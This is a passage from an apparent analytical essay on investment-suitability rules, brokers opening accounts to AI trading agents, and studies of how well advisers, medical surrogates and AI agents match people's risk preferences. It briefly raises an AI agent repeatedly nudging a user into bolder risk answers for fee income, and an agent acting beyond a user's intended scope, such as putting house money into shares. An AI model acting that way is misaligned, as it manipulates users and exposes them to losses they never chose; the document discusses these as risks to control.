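A client may refuse to disclose what she has saved elsewhere. In the EU, a firm can't advise her or manage her money if it lacks necessary information about her. FINRA lets a broker make a recommendation without some facts if the other facts it has are sufficient, but the broker may not make assumptions about what she declined to answer. SEC staff think a firm should generally decline to advise her until it has sufficient information.

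Regulators mostly prefer no advice to a cautious guess, whereas Buchak's Risk Principle would have the adviser treat a client whose risk tolerance is unknown as very cautious. Declining to advise protects the client from a bad recommendation, but it may also leave her money in cash for years, a loss that complaint files don't record. The rule against assumptions also counts against defaults based on age and sex, since a broker who infers a woman's risk tolerance from other women's answers is making an assumption about her.

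When people who invest together, such as a couple, can't agree on their objectives or whose finances to go by, ESMA says the firm should use the most conservative objectives and the weakest financial situation, or refuse to serve them. If an AI agent managing a couple's joint account averaged their answers instead, it could choose a portfolio that exposes one of them to losses they can't afford.

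The first client's answers are complete but hard to reconcile. ESMA requires firms to look at a client's information as a whole and contact her about important contradictions, such as a cautious profile combined with ambitious goals. A robo-adviser can show an alert when answers clash and suggest reconsidering them. In the US, FINRA allows brokers to rely on a customer's answers unless "red flags" indicate that the answers are wrong, and expects brokers to clarify her intent when her objectives conflict.

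The adviser could learn from a conversation that she believes a broad fund of shares can't lose much in 18 months, and should then correct her and ask again. If she could postpone the purchase for five years, her capacity is larger than it looked. Or she may have been thinking about her pension when she answered. FINRA allows a customer to have different profiles for different accounts if the firm has evidence she wants this and doesn't use one account's profile to justify a trade in another. Her pension could then hold 80% in stocks while the money for the house stays in the bank. An AI agent should likewise record a separate risk tolerance for each goal, because a single profile would be wrong for at least one of this client's goals.

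### When the profile changes

Six months later she inherits $200,000. She now has $300,000 and still needs $90,000, so she could buy the house even after losing 70% of her savings. Her capacity for loss now exceeds her stated tolerance of 50%, so her tolerance sets the limit.

The firm has to find out when a client's circumstances change. SEC staff expect brokers to update a profile before making a recommendation if they know, or have reason to believe, that it has changed. The staff's examples of such changes are the birth of a child, marriage, divorce and retirement. Brokers must also try to update account records periodically. Investment advisers have a more continuous duty to adjust their advice as circumstances change. ESMA lets each firm decide how often to update profiles but expects more frequent updates for clients whose profiles give them access to riskier products. The firm must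 tell the client when new information moves her to a riskier or more conservative profile.

A firm should be suspicious if a client's risk tolerance rises from 5 to 9 two days before she buys a risky fund and nothing else in her life has changed, because a salesperson may have talked her into the higher score. ESMA recommends that firms look for profiles that change too often or shortly before a trade, and refer such cases to their compliance staff.

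An AI agent can ask about risk far more often than a human adviser can, and averaging the answers makes them more reliable. But asking often also gives the agent more chances to talk a user into a bolder answer, which is especially concerning if its developer earns a fee on each trade. The developer should log every question and answer so that someone can check whether a higher risk-tolerance score came from new facts or from leading questions.

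### When the client insists

Now suppose the client, before any inheritance, insists on putting the whole $100,000 into one technology company's shares. The adviser can't recommend it, and the firm may not get around the rule, as ESMA explains in a 2016 answer reproduced in Better Regulation's *Transactions on unsuitable products* (2016). For example, the firm may not emphasise only the product's good points so that the client buys it on her "own initiative", or alter her profile to fit the product when her situation hasn't really changed.

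A European firm may carry out a client's unprompted order for ordinary listed shares once it has clearly told her that it won't assess whether they are appropriate for her. For a complex product, such as an option, the firm must ask about her knowledge and experience and warn her if the product seems inappropriate, but MiFID II doesn't forbid the sale after the warning. British rules also cover "insistent clients", who want to trade against their adviser's advice. The adviser explains why the trade goes against the advice and what the risks are, and obtains the client's acknowledgement, preferably in her own words. In the US, suitability duties apply to recommendations, so a broker may fill an order that the customer placed unprompted.

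The law therefore limits what the adviser may recommend but leaves the client free to act against the advice, much as section two proposed for an AI agent. Advising and trading are harder to keep separate when the same software does both. A user who replies "do it anyway" in a chat window may not realise that she is giving up the legal protection that comes with advice, so the agent should ask her to confirm the order on a separate screen that states this.

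### What supervisors have found

In *Assessing suitability* (2011), the Financial Services Authority, then the British regulator, reviewed 11 risk-profiling tools and found that nine had weaknesses that could produce flawed results. About half of the client files it had judged unsuitable between 2008 and 2010 had failed because the investment didn't match the risk the client was willing and able to take.

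The weaknesses included poorly worded questions, scores that depended too heavily on a single answer, and the lack of a step to identify people who should stay in cash. The last weakness matters for the client with the house purchase, because a tool whose safest portfolio is 30% stocks would put at least that much of her money in stocks, and she could end up $4,000 short.

Automation did not remove these problems. The FCA reported in 2018 that many of the seven automated portfolio services it reviewed did not properly assess clients' knowledge, objectives and capacity for loss. In 2021 SEC examiners reported that nearly all the electronic advice providers they had examined received deficiency letters. Not every deficiency concerned suitability, but some firms had based their advice on only a few pieces of information about the client.

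ESMA now considers tools that classify clients broadly to be unfit for purpose. On a strict reading, this rules out using Clatterbuck and colleagues' five classes to choose investments. But finer classes would not have helped the client with the house purchase, because a tool with fifty classes and no information about the purchase would still have placed that client near the top of the scale.

ESMA also requires firms to test the algorithms behind their recommendations. A firm must document what the algorithm is for, keep a written test plan with cases and results, record every change, and be ready to suspend advice if an error is likely to make it unsuitable. These requirements suit a questionnaire with a fixed scoring table, where the same answers always lead to the same portfolio. A language model may recommend different portfolios from the same answers, so a firm would have to run each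 test case many times and decide how much variation to accept.

### FINRA on AI agents

These rules still apply when brokerage firms use AI. *GenAI*, the AI chapter of FINRA's 2026 oversight report, describes FINRA's rules as technologically neutral, so a recommendation from a firm's chatbot carries the same duties as one from its staff. The law firm Debevoise reached the same conclusion in *Agentic AI in Retail Investing* (2025).

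FINRA's list of risks for AI agents includes acting without human approval, reasoning in steps that are hard to trace, and lacking specialist knowledge. FINRA also warns that agents may act "beyond the user's actual or intended scope and authority". An agent can stay within its actual authority and still do something the user never intended. Suppose the client with the house purchase lets an assistant trade in her account and tells it to "get a better return than the bank". The account settings allow it to buy any share, so it has actual authority to invest the $90,000 in shares. She never intended that, but checking the account's permissions would not reveal the problem.

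In *Emerging Trend in GenAI* (January 2026), FINRA's Greg Ruppert sorts firms' AI agents into six types, from conversational agents to trade execution agents, which analyse markets, form strategies and place orders with varying human oversight. The post creates no new legal requirements. FINRA suggests controls such as human approval at certain points, records of what an agent did and limits on what it can do, but leaves the choice to firms. Almazora (2026) reports in *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* that AI agents also feature in FINRA's report for 2027.

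All this guidance concerns agents that brokerage firms use. During 2026, several firms also began to admit agents that their customers bring.

### Who owes a duty when the user brings the agent

The crypto exchange Coinbase launched Coinbase for Agents on 11 June 2026. It lets assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude connect to a user's account and trade or make payments within limits the user sets. Robinhood, a US broker, had opened share trading to customers' agents on 27 May, according to Finder's *Is agentic trading safe?* (2026). The German broker Scalable Capital has since opened its platform to the main AI assistants, according to The News International's *Your AI agent can now trade your money* (2026).

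An older robo-adviser asks a few questions and assigns the customer one of its set portfolios. A user might, for example, tell a general assistant to reduce exposure if volatility rises dramatically, and the assistant has to decide what "dramatically" means for her. That is a judgement about her risk tolerance, which she may never have been asked about.

Finder's *What happens to your money* (2026) compares the firms' terms. Robinhood's customers assume all risk for trades their agents make, and the company does not control, supervise or audit the agents. The broker Public, which offers its own agents, makes the customer solely responsible for deciding whether a strategy is suitable.

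Such terms would not protect a firm that had made a recommendation. FINRA does not let brokers disclaim their suitability duties, and ESMA objects even to firms giving clients the impression that the client decides what is suitable. But the American duty begins only when a broker recommends something. If a customer's own assistant picks a share and the broker merely fills the order, the broker has probably recommended nothing and so has no suitability duty.

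This argument has limits. FINRA decides case by case what counts as a recommendation, and it treats a broker who trades for a customer without informing her as having implicitly recommended the trade. A broker that promotes particular agents or displays ready-made strategies for agents to follow would have a weaker defence than one that only provides a connection. Crypto raises a separate problem, because Regulation Best Interest covers only securities, and US regulators don't treat bitcoin as a security.

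The AI developer is the other candidate. US law generally treats a business that advises people about securities for pay as an investment adviser, and Debevoise notes that providers of agentic investment tools have to consider whether they must register as advisers or brokers. A developer can reply that it sells a general assistant, which customers also use for recipes and tax forms. That reply is reasonable if the assistant explains what a bond is, but much less convincing if it knows a user's savings, chooses her shares and buys them, as a portfolio manager does.

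In June 2026 seven Democratic members of Congress, including Foster and Sherman (2026), asked the SEC whether a customer's choice of an outside agent relieves the broker of any duties, when an agent's developer must register, and whether agents or the people who provide them must act in the user's best interest. They also urged the SEC to return to its 2023 proposal, withdrawn in 2025, on conflicts of interest in brokers' and advisers' predictive software. They requested answers by 31 July. A blogger found no public reply by 13 August (elmerdata.ai, 2026, *Why Is the SEC So Silent About Agentic Trading?*).

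Until the SEC or a court decides otherwise, a US user who connects a general assistant to her brokerage account should assume that nobody owes her a suitability duty, because the broker hasn't advised her and the developer hasn't agreed to be her adviser.

European law leaves a similar gap. If the user's agent orders a complex product, the broker must check the user's knowledge and experience. The ESMA (2019) briefing on this test explains that the broker is checking whether the user can understand the risks. The test doesn't cover the agent, even though the agent chose the product, so an experienced investor could pass while her agent misunderstands what it is buying.

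Existing rules on human representatives offer a better model. When several clients appoint one person to act for them, ESMA has the firm assess the representative's knowledge and experience but the clients' own finances and objectives. For a trust, FINRA expects a broker to consider the trustee's experience together with the trust's risk tolerance. Under the same approach, an AI agent would be tested for competence, and its user would be assessed for risk tolerance and capacity. The developer could pay to test each version of an agent once, but the broker or developer would still have to ask each user about herself.

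### Spending limits and risk profiles

For now, users get spending limits instead of a suitability assessment. Robinhood keeps an agent's money in a separate account that the customer funds, notifies the customer of each trade, and lets them disconnect the agent at any time. The News International describes an emerging standard that includes caps on order size, blocked withdrawals, bans on trading with borrowed money, and approval before the agent sells long-term holdings.

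These controls are good at stopping blunders. On 22 February 2026, a trading bot called Lobstar Wilde tried to send a stranger a small tip in cryptocurrency but sent its entire holdings, which it reported were worth about $250,000. Its builder, an OpenAI employee, had instructed it to "make no mistakes". A cap on each payment would have prevented the loss, whatever the builder's risk tolerance.

A separate account can also protect a user's risk capacity. If the client with the house purchase gives her agent $10,000, and the agent can't borrow or take positions that could lose more than they cost, the agent can't lose her other $90,000. But she has to choose the right amount herself, and no single platform has a full record of her investments. If she opens three such accounts with three brokers, each one is within her capacity, but together they put $30,000 at risk. An adviser who had asked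 about her other investments, as both FINRA's rule and Regulation Best Interest require, would have caught this.

An agent can learn even less about risk tolerance from a spending limit. Suppose two users each give an agent $10,000, and one has a ρ of 2.5 and the other a ρ of 5. Under the last section's formula for dividing money between cash and shares, the first should have $5,000 in shares and the second $2,500. Both have the same limit, which allows the agent to put everything into one company's shares or leave it all in cash.

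A cap on order size also doesn't limit how many orders an agent can place. With a cap of $1,000, a hundred orders can still move $100,000. The suitability rules address this by requiring that a series of trades not be excessive as a whole. If an agent replaces its entire portfolio every week and each replacement costs 0.1%, it spends about 5.2% of the account over a year, even though no single trade would look alarming. That is slightly more than the 5-point advantage over cash that the last section assumed for shares.

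Limits can even increase risk. Suppose the client had put all her savings into shares before she connected the agent, and now wants it to move $90,000 into the bank. With a cap of $1,000 per order and one order a day, the sale would take 90 trading days, more than four months, and the unsold part of the house money would stay exposed to the market. A rule requiring her approval for every sale would have a similar effect if she were travelling when prices fell. Developers should therefore set separate limits for trades that add risk and trades that reduce it, which they can do only if the agent has a record of what the money is for and when the user needs it.

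## How closely human advisers and proxies follow the people they act for

The suitability rules require an adviser to find out how much risk a client is willing to take, but the client's portfolio may not reflect her answer. In *Retail Financial Advice*, Foerster, Linnainmaa and colleagues (2017) tested whether it does, using transaction records from four Canadian financial firms with more than 10,000 advisers and 800,000 clients. The records included what clients had told the firms about their risk tolerance, investment horizon, income and financial knowledge.

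### Client traits and adviser effects

Advisers took risk tolerance into account. The least risk-tolerant clients held 40% of their portfolios in stocks on average, and the most risk-tolerant held 80%. But clients with similar traits held very different portfolios. All the recorded traits together explained only 12% of the variation in the share held in stocks, while the adviser's identity alone explained 22%. Traits and adviser together explained 30%. Knowing all of a client's traits would reduce the typical error in guessing their share in stocks by about 6%, or by about 16% if the adviser were also known.

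The figures for advisers come from a method called fixed effects, which treats each client's portfolio as a sum:

share in stocks = effect of client's traits + adviser effect + year effect + unexplained remainder

The adviser effect is a single number that applies to all of an adviser's clients. If it is +10, a client whose traits predict 60% in stocks should hold about 70%. Moving from an adviser at the 25th percentile of this effect to one at the 75th adds 20 percentage points to a client's expected share in stocks. According to Foerster and colleagues' 2014 working paper, an earlier version of the study, that is about the difference between clients who report "low to moderate" risk tolerance and "high" risk tolerance.

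Unreliable answers could make advisers look less attentive than they are. If the clients' answers were only as reliable as the average self-report of risk attitude (0.61, as mentioned earlier), correcting for the noise would raise the 12% to about 20%. Most of the variation would still be unrelated to what clients had told the firm.

Clients may also choose advisers who think as they do, so the adviser effect may partly reflect the clients' own boldness. To check, Foerster and colleagues looked at clients who had to change advisers because theirs had died, retired or resigned. These clients' portfolios moved away from what the old adviser's clients held and towards what the new adviser's clients held. If clients had chosen bold advisers because they were bold themselves, they should have stayed bold after the change.

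The working paper also includes a fixed effect for each of these clients, which captures every lasting difference between them, including those that no form recorded. Client effects alone explained 31.3% of the variation in new investments, adviser effects alone explained 30.3%, and the two together explained 47.5%. So advisers still mattered a great deal, but clients mattered about as much, which the 12% figure does not show. Some advisers probably responded to what they learned in conversation. Because these advisers could not trade without a client's agreement, some clients probably also insisted on what they wanted.

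### Advisers' own portfolios

Over half of the advisers in the working paper kept investments at their own firm, so Foerster and colleagues could compare these advisers' portfolios with their clients'. For every extra 10 percentage points that an adviser held in stocks, clients with the same traits held about 2.5 points more. An adviser with 90% in stocks would give a client about 10 points more than an adviser with 50% would. An adviser's own stock share was the strongest predictor of how advisers differed in the stock share they gave clients, but a model that included it still explained only 15% of those differences.

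The working paper suggests that advisers project their own preferences and beliefs onto clients. Which of the two they project matters a good deal for an AI agent. For a client with a ρ of 2.5, the earlier formula for dividing money between cash and shares puts 50% in shares if the adviser expects them to return 5 percentage points more than cash, and 30% if the adviser expects 3 points more. Two advisers with these expectations would both respect the client's risk tolerance exactly, but their recommendations would differ by 20 percentage points because their beliefs about returns differ.

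*The Misguided Beliefs of Financial Advisors* (Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero, 2021) found that Canadian advisers typically invest their own money the way they advise clients to, and continue to do so after leaving the industry. They are therefore unlikely to invest this way purely to persuade clients, since former advisers have none. The finding is consistent with advisers holding mistaken beliefs about markets, but also with advisers assuming that their own risk tolerance is normal.

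Portfolio records also can't show what the clients would have endorsed. In 2001 Canada raised the cost of operating as an adviser everywhere except Quebec, and the share of households with an adviser fell by about 4 percentage points relative to Quebec. The working paper uses this change to estimate that having an adviser raised the proportion of a household's portfolio held in stocks by 30 percentage points. These households may have been needlessly afraid of stocks and glad of the help, or they may have given in to a salesperson, but their portfolios would look the same in either case. To measure how closely advisers followed their clients' wishes, someone would have had to show each client the likely gains and losses and ask which portfolio she wanted.

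### Different advisers, identical clients

Researchers can also prevent clients from choosing like-minded advisers by using fictional clients. Baeckström, Marsh and Silvester (2021), in *Variations in Investment Advice Provision*, gave 129 British advisers the same ten descriptions of millionaires and asked them to recommend one of seven portfolios for each. On average, the advisers sensibly recommended less risk for older clients and more for wealthier and more experienced ones. But their recommendations for the same client varied greatly, and unmeasured differences between advisers influenced the recommendations as much as the clients' characteristics did. Each description had a male and a female version, and advisers recommended very slightly safer portfolios for the women.

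*Financial advice behavior* (Baeckström and Matkovskyy, 2025) used the same method with 190 private-banking advisers in Western Europe, who also reported their own holdings and those of their real clients. The advisers held 41% of their own money in shares and their clients held 28%, so the advisers weren't simply giving clients their own allocation. But advisers who held more in shares than their colleagues also had clients who held more. A difference of one standard deviation between advisers went with a difference of 0.3 standard deviations between their clients. Advisers' own holdings mattered less consistently in their advice to the fictional clients, mainly raising the odds that they recommended the riskiest portfolios. This contrast may be partly because real clients can choose their advisers.

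When two advisers recommend very different portfolios for the same person, at least one of them isn't recommending the one she would like best. Neither study can show which adviser is closer, because the clients were invented and had no preferences beyond what was in the file. InvestmentNews' *Advisors' equity recommendations often exceed client preferences, study finds* allows a limited comparison with real investors. It reports two surveys from 2024, one of 400 advisers and one of 1,016 investors. For a retired couple aged 65 with average risk tolerance, advisers on average suggested 48% in stocks, while investors in that position preferred 39%. For more cautious couples, both averages were around 30%. These averages come from separate groups, so they could hide much larger mismatches between a particular adviser and client.

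### Choosing for a stranger

Advisers earn fees and may think they know more than their clients. In laboratory experiments, ordinary people choose gambles for a stranger, which removes both complications. In most of these experiments, choosing costs the participant nothing, so one who doesn't care about the stranger has no reason to think about the choice.

In *I Choose For You*, Agranov, Echenique and Saito (2026) had participants weigh the stranger's outcomes against their own money. For herself, the median participant found $9 for sure about as good as an even chance of $18.50 or nothing. The researchers multiplied both amounts by 1.5, then measured how much money for herself such a participant considered as good as the stranger getting $13.50 for sure, and how much as good as the stranger getting an even chance of $27.75 or nothing. If she valued the sure payment more, she was more cautious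 for the stranger than for herself.

Of the 267 American adults in the analysis, Agranov and colleagues classed 54 as selfish because they repeatedly preferred even the smallest payment to themselves. The others divided as follows:

| Attitude when choosing for the stranger | Gamble with a 50% chance of winning | Gamble with an 80% chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| More cautious than for self | 45% | 39% |
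| Equally cautious | 31% | 33% |
| Less cautious than for self | 24% | 28% |

Under the constant-relative-risk-aversion formula, the average ρ was 0.38 for the participants' own money and 0.45 for the stranger's. At those values, an even chance of $100 or nothing is worth about $33 when people choose for themselves and $28 when they choose for someone else. The 0.07 difference in ρ is small compared with the average difference of 0.45 between two tasks in which Holzmeister and Stefan's students chose only for themselves.

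Whether people are more cautious for themselves or for a stranger also depends on the method. When choosing for the stranger cost nothing, most of the same people were more cautious for themselves (60% with the even gamble and 56% with the other). Agranov and colleagues trust the costly version more because its estimates better predicted answers to a question they had held back. But it may not be the better model of an adviser or an AI agent, since neither normally gives up its own money whenever the client gains.

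They also conclude that a participant's own attitude to risk doesn't predict her attitude on the stranger's behalf, which would contradict the Canadian evidence. Their test is poorly suited to showing this. Each participant valued, on the stranger's behalf, a sure payment and a gamble that she had found equally good for herself. A participant who applied her own attitude to the stranger would value the two equally, however cautious she was. This kind of projection would therefore produce the nearly flat relationship they report between a participant's own caution and the gap between her two valuations.

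Across many experiments, people take about as much risk for others as for themselves, on average. Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney (2019), in *Do our risk preferences change when we make decisions for others?*, combined 78 results from 49 studies with 7,576 participants and found no overall difference, although the area of life and the wording of the choice had some effect. Polman and Wu's meta-analysis, *Decision making for others involving risk* (2020), addressed the conflict between studies that find people bolder, more cautious or no different when choosing for others, and also found at most a very small average difference. Mayiwar, in *(Almost) No Evidence of Self–Other Differences in Risk Preferences and Cognitive Processing*, reached a similar result in four experiments with professionals.

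Proxies can serve people very badly even when the average shift is zero. If half of all proxies are much too bold and half are much too timid, their errors cancel out in the average, but nobody gets the risk she wants. These experiments mostly can't detect this because they compare people's choices for a stranger with their choices for themselves, without considering what the stranger wants. The stakes are also low. Participants in the 2026 experiment generated average earnings of about $9, including what went to the strangers.

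### Relatives who decide for patients

Medical researchers have measured more directly how closely proxies follow the people they act for. They ask a patient what treatment she would want in a hypothetical situation where she can't speak for herself, and separately ask a relative to predict her answer. Many of the treatments are gambles. Resuscitation, for example, may restore a patient to her old life or leave her severely disabled.

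*The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006), a review by David Shalowitz and colleagues, combined 16 studies of how well surrogates, who make medical decisions for patients, predict the treatment those patients would want. Across 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates, the surrogates were right 68% of the time. Surrogates chosen by the patient were no more accurate than those appointed by law, and earlier conversations about treatment didn't improve accuracy.

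*Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* (Clayton, Supiano and colleagues, 2024) reports similar figures. In studies of dementia, relatives predicted patients' wishes with a median accuracy of 71%, and the middle half of results fell between 64% and 75%. The review is more encouraging about conversation, because relatives who had discussed the patient's wishes were more accurate in two studies, though others found no such benefit. In an experiment with only 14 pairs of patients and relatives, a third of the relatives who heard a description of advanced dementia predicted correctly, while all of those who watched a video of a patient did. Some relatives may therefore know the patient well enough but misunderstand what the illness is like.

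*A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* found that people believed they should follow their partner's wishes but could not entirely put their own aside. It suggests that some apparent misjudgements arise because the partners differ in their attitudes to risk.

Relatives are also overconfident. *I Wish I Knew* (Meier, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 667 people aged 50 and over in Switzerland whose partners had answered the same questions. More than 80% thought they knew their partner's wishes rather well or very well, but the share who answered correctly ranged from 35% to 81%, depending on the question. On three questions about treatment, respondents averaged 1.9 correct answers.

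That score is worse than it looks. About 95% of the respondents wanted to forgo life-prolonging treatment if there was no real hope of recovering their faculties, 63% wanted resuscitation in their current health, and 59% would accept reduced awareness to escape unbearable symptoms. A stranger who knew only these percentages and always gave the most common answer would average about 2.2 out of 3. (The comparison is slightly unfair to the partners, who could also answer "don't know".)

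Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, had already tried such a rule. It predicted that a patient would want life-saving treatment if there was at least a 1% chance of recovering the ability to reason, remember and communicate, and would refuse it otherwise. The rule was right in 78.5% of cases without using any information about the individual patient. Surrogates had often known the patient for decades but were no more accurate on average, predicting correctly in 78.4% of the same cases. These cases were easier than those in the full review.

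Surrogates can have a high match rate even when they have no insight into what patients want. Another study called *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, on stroke treatment, asked 200 patients whether they would want a clot-dissolving drug, and 195 said yes. Their surrogates predicted correctly in 192 cases, or 96%, so a rule that assumed everyone wanted the drug would have been right more often. Researchers correct for this with kappa, a score that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement chance would produce given how common each answer is. Kappa was only 0.18 for the drug and −0.02 for a question about joining a certain kind of clinical trial.

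All these studies use hypothetical cases. A healthy person imagining a coma may want something different once she is ill, and a relative may judge worse in a hospital than when filling in a questionnaire. But because the patient and the relative answer the same question, comparing their answers is the best available measure of how well one person can predict another's choice under risk.

### An AI proxy for resuscitation decisions

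In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, Sim, Quek and colleagues (2026) let people train an AI agent to decide for them whether to attempt resuscitation. Fifteen participants in Singapore, all over 40, told an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o about their preferences and worked through five scenarios with it, ranging from a treatable infection to the last weeks of a terminal illness. The participants and the agent agreed on 65 of 75 decisions (86.7%).

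This is well above the 68% for human surrogates, but the two figures aren't comparable. The participants had just told the agent what they wanted, whereas surrogates often had to rely on old conversations or none. The participants' choices may also have been easier to predict. Two scenarios described a fairly good prognosis and three described advanced decline, so a rule that chose resuscitation in the first two and refused it in the rest might have scored well without any information about the participants. Even if the 75 decisions were independent, the uncertainty would be about 8 percentage points either way.

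Not all the participants wanted a machine to have the final say. Some saw the agent as a way to work out their own wishes or as an advocate that could defend those wishes to their family, and others would let it decide only if a human approved the decision. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility*, a June 2026 article, notes that research has not yet shown whether AI predicts patients' preferences better or worse than surrogates do.

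### What to compare an AI agent with

To compare an AI agent with a human who normally does the job, researchers would have to give both the same cases and measure how often each matches the principal's own choice. In yes-or-no medical decisions, the human can be expected to match about 70% of the time. There is no equivalent figure for portfolios, because none of the studies of advisers recorded which portfolio each client would have chosen if she had understood the options.

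Using the Canadian 12% as a substitute would be a mistake. If a program set each client's share in stocks by a fixed formula based on age and stated risk tolerance, those two traits would explain 100% of the variation, even if every client's share were twice what she wanted.

When a human adviser or proxy does no better than a crude rule, an AI agent should have to beat the rule as well as the human. The rule might be to choose the most common answer in a medical case or the average portfolio among people of the client's age. Life-cycle funds already apply a rule of this kind, adjusting the share in stocks only to the investor's age. Foerster and colleagues found that advised portfolios cost 2.5% a year, 1.5 percentage points more than these funds. On an account of C$68,000, about the average in the working paper, the difference is roughly C$1,000 a year. An AI agent that charged much less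 than an adviser but tailored no better than a life-cycle fund would save the client money without following her risk tolerance any more closely.

The principal should also answer some of the questions twice, because nobody can predict a choice she makes almost at random. The article on medical futility cites evidence that about 30% of patients change their end-of-life preferences unpredictably. How often a person agrees with her own earlier answers is a useful guide to how accurately an agent can predict them, though an agent can do better. For example, someone who picks the safe option nine times out of ten, at random, will agree with her previous answer only 82% of the time, while an agent that always predicts the safe option will be right 90% of the time.

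Finally, the comparison should record whether the errors lean towards too much risk or too little. The median adviser in the Canadian working paper had 24 clients, so an adviser who is 10 points too bold does limited damage, and a timid colleague offsets some of it in the overall figures. One AI model may advise millions of people. If its advice leans towards a risk attitude of its own, all those users will be too exposed to the same market fall, or will all miss the same gains, even if its match rate is higher than any human adviser's.

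## Experiments in which people instruct an AI agent

Most people tell an AI agent what they want in a sentence or two. They could instead show it some of their past choices and let it infer what they want. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, compared the two methods for decisions under risk. They also recorded what each person later chose for herself, so unlike the studies of financial advisers, they could measure how closely an agent's choices matched hers.

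### How the experiment worked

Ellis and Huang recruited American adults online and gave each 13 choices between two lotteries. Two choices were easy because one lottery was plainly better or paid much more on average. Five were hard, with closer average payoffs, more possible prizes and no obvious rule of thumb for choosing. The other six were variants of Allais's pairs.

Each person then wrote an instruction for an AI agent that would choose between similar lotteries for her. She could look back at her 13 choices while writing, and she had to spend at least a minute on it. The instructions averaged 239 characters, or about 40 words. After writing her instruction, she made 13 new choices. The researchers didn't tell her that they would use these to grade the agents, since she might then have tried to agree with her own instruction.

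Ellis and Huang set up two agents for each person using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Data-AI received the person's first 13 choices, and Prompt-AI received only her instruction. An agent's match rate is the share of her 13 new choices that it predicted correctly.

Each participant earned $5 plus the result of one lottery. A random draw picked that lottery from one of four sets of choices: Data-AI's, Prompt-AI's, those of the agent the participant had said they would rather use, or the participant's own. An agent's choice therefore decided the bonus three times out of four, so a careless instruction could cost the participant money. Of the 296 people who finished, Ellis and Huang excluded six whose instructions contained no useful information (one wrote "select A") and 23 who had pasted in text, leaving 267.

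### What the agents got right

| What the prediction used | Average match rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
| Her instruction | 71% |
| An instruction that Claude wrote from her 13 choices | 73% |
| Her 13 choices | 74% |
| A value of ρ estimated from her 13 choices, without a language model | 75% |

An agent that knew nothing about the person was still right about two thirds of the time, because nearly everyone prefers the same lottery in some of the questions. Using the person's instruction raised accuracy by about 6 percentage points, and using her choices instead raised it by about 9. The difference is statistically reliable but amounts to less than half a question out of 13. It was similar for every type of question. Accuracy was 99% with her choices and 95% with her instruction on easy questions, 69% and 66% on hard ones, and 70% and 66% on Allais-type ones.

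An agent needed only two of a user's choices to do as well as an agent given an instruction, as long as the choices came from the hard or the Allais-type questions. Two choices from easy questions raised the match rate only to 68%, since people mostly answer those questions alike. Each further choice helped less. A developer could therefore ask users two or three well-chosen questions instead of asking them for an instruction.

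The 75% in the last row comes from the constant-relative-risk-aversion formula, with an allowance for random errors. It is statistically indistinguishable from Data-AI's 74%, so the language model did no better than a formula that summarizes the choices in one number. For decisions this simple, a developer might prefer the formula because anyone can check how it produces its answer.

### Why the instructions did worse

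Ellis and Huang conclude that people have trouble putting their preferences into words. Their main evidence is that the instructions Claude wrote nearly closed the gap. Claude's instructions were more than six times as long as people's and used words such as "expected" and "value" seven times as often. People's instructions used words such as "highest" and "chance" five times as often as Claude's.

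This shows that a text can contain the information. It is weaker evidence about why people's texts contained less of it, because Claude wrote its instructions by studying the choices. A person may never have noticed that she takes the sure payment whenever the averages are close, and then better writing would not have helped her. She may also have described how she would like to choose instead of how she does.

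Ellis and Huang's regression predicts that the two agents' match rates will differ by 16 points, in either direction, when a person's instruction has nothing in common with Claude's, and by about 8 points when the two instructions are identical. This doesn't support their claim that the gap "essentially closes" as the instructions become more similar. Similarity explains only 1.3% of the variation in the gap.

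People also misjudge their own preferences about writing help. Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026), in *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, asked 50 people to compare situations in which an AI might offer to draft something for them. The participants ranked urgency as the most important consideration, but it had no influence on which situations they picked. Their choices depended most on how much effort the writing would take. Predictions based on what people said were right 57.7% of the time, and predictions based on their choices were right 61.3% of the time, about the same small gap as in the lottery experiment.

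### When the instruction and the choices conflict

Ellis and Huang repeated the analysis with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and found similar match rates, except that the instructions GPT-5.4 wrote were no better than people's own, at 71%. When GPT-5.4 followed instructions written by Claude, its match rate rose to 74%. The benefit of AI-written instructions therefore depends on which model writes them.

The two models also handled conflicts between the choices and the instruction differently. Data-AI and Prompt-AI disagreed on 25% of questions with Claude and 28% with GPT-5.4. On those questions, an agent given both the choices and the instruction followed the instruction 67% of the time with Claude and 49% with GPT-5.4. Ellis and Huang suggest that Anthropic's training gives more weight to what users say they want, but they did not test this, and the models differ in many other ways.

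Favoring the instruction probably made Claude somewhat less accurate. Each question has two possible answers, so when the agents disagree, exactly one of them is right. The gap between their match rates therefore comes entirely from these disagreements. The published figures imply that Data-AI was right in about 57% of them and Prompt-AI in about 43%. When the two agreed, they were right about 80% of the time.

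When a user's instruction and her past choices conflict, neither is much more reliable than a coin toss, so a fixed rule for preferring one would gain little. Detecting the conflict is more useful, because these are the decisions on which the agent is most likely to be wrong. If such a decision is large and irreversible, the agent should tell the user about the conflict and let her decide.

### Do some people do better with instructions?

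Data-AI had the higher match rate for 46% of people and Prompt-AI for 28%, while the rest tied. Ellis and Huang describe this as substantial variation between people. But the two agents disagreed on only about three of each person's 13 questions, so luck had a lot to do with which one came out ahead. Suppose there were no real differences between people, and Data-AI had the same 57% chance of being right in every disagreement. Chance alone would then produce almost the same split:

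| | Data-AI ahead | Prompt-AI ahead | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed | 46% | 28% | 27% |
| Expected if everyone were alike | 49% | 29% | 22% |

The link with Allais-type choices is better evidence that people differ. Ellis and Huang counted how many times, out of a possible four, each person's first choices reversed in a way that expected utility rules out. For people with no reversals, the two agents did about equally well, at 77% and 78%. For people with four reversals, the regression predicts 61% for the agent that learned from instructions and 68% for the one that learned from choices. Ellis and Huang suggest that such people have more complicated preferences, which their choices reveal without their having to explain them.

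Some of these reversals may just be inconsistency. *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization* (Agranov and Ortoleva, 2015), an earlier laboratory experiment, found that people who changed their answers when a question was repeated also tended to make Allais-type choices. Inconsistency would explain why both match rates fall as reversals increase, but it doesn't so easily explain why the rate based on instructions falls faster.

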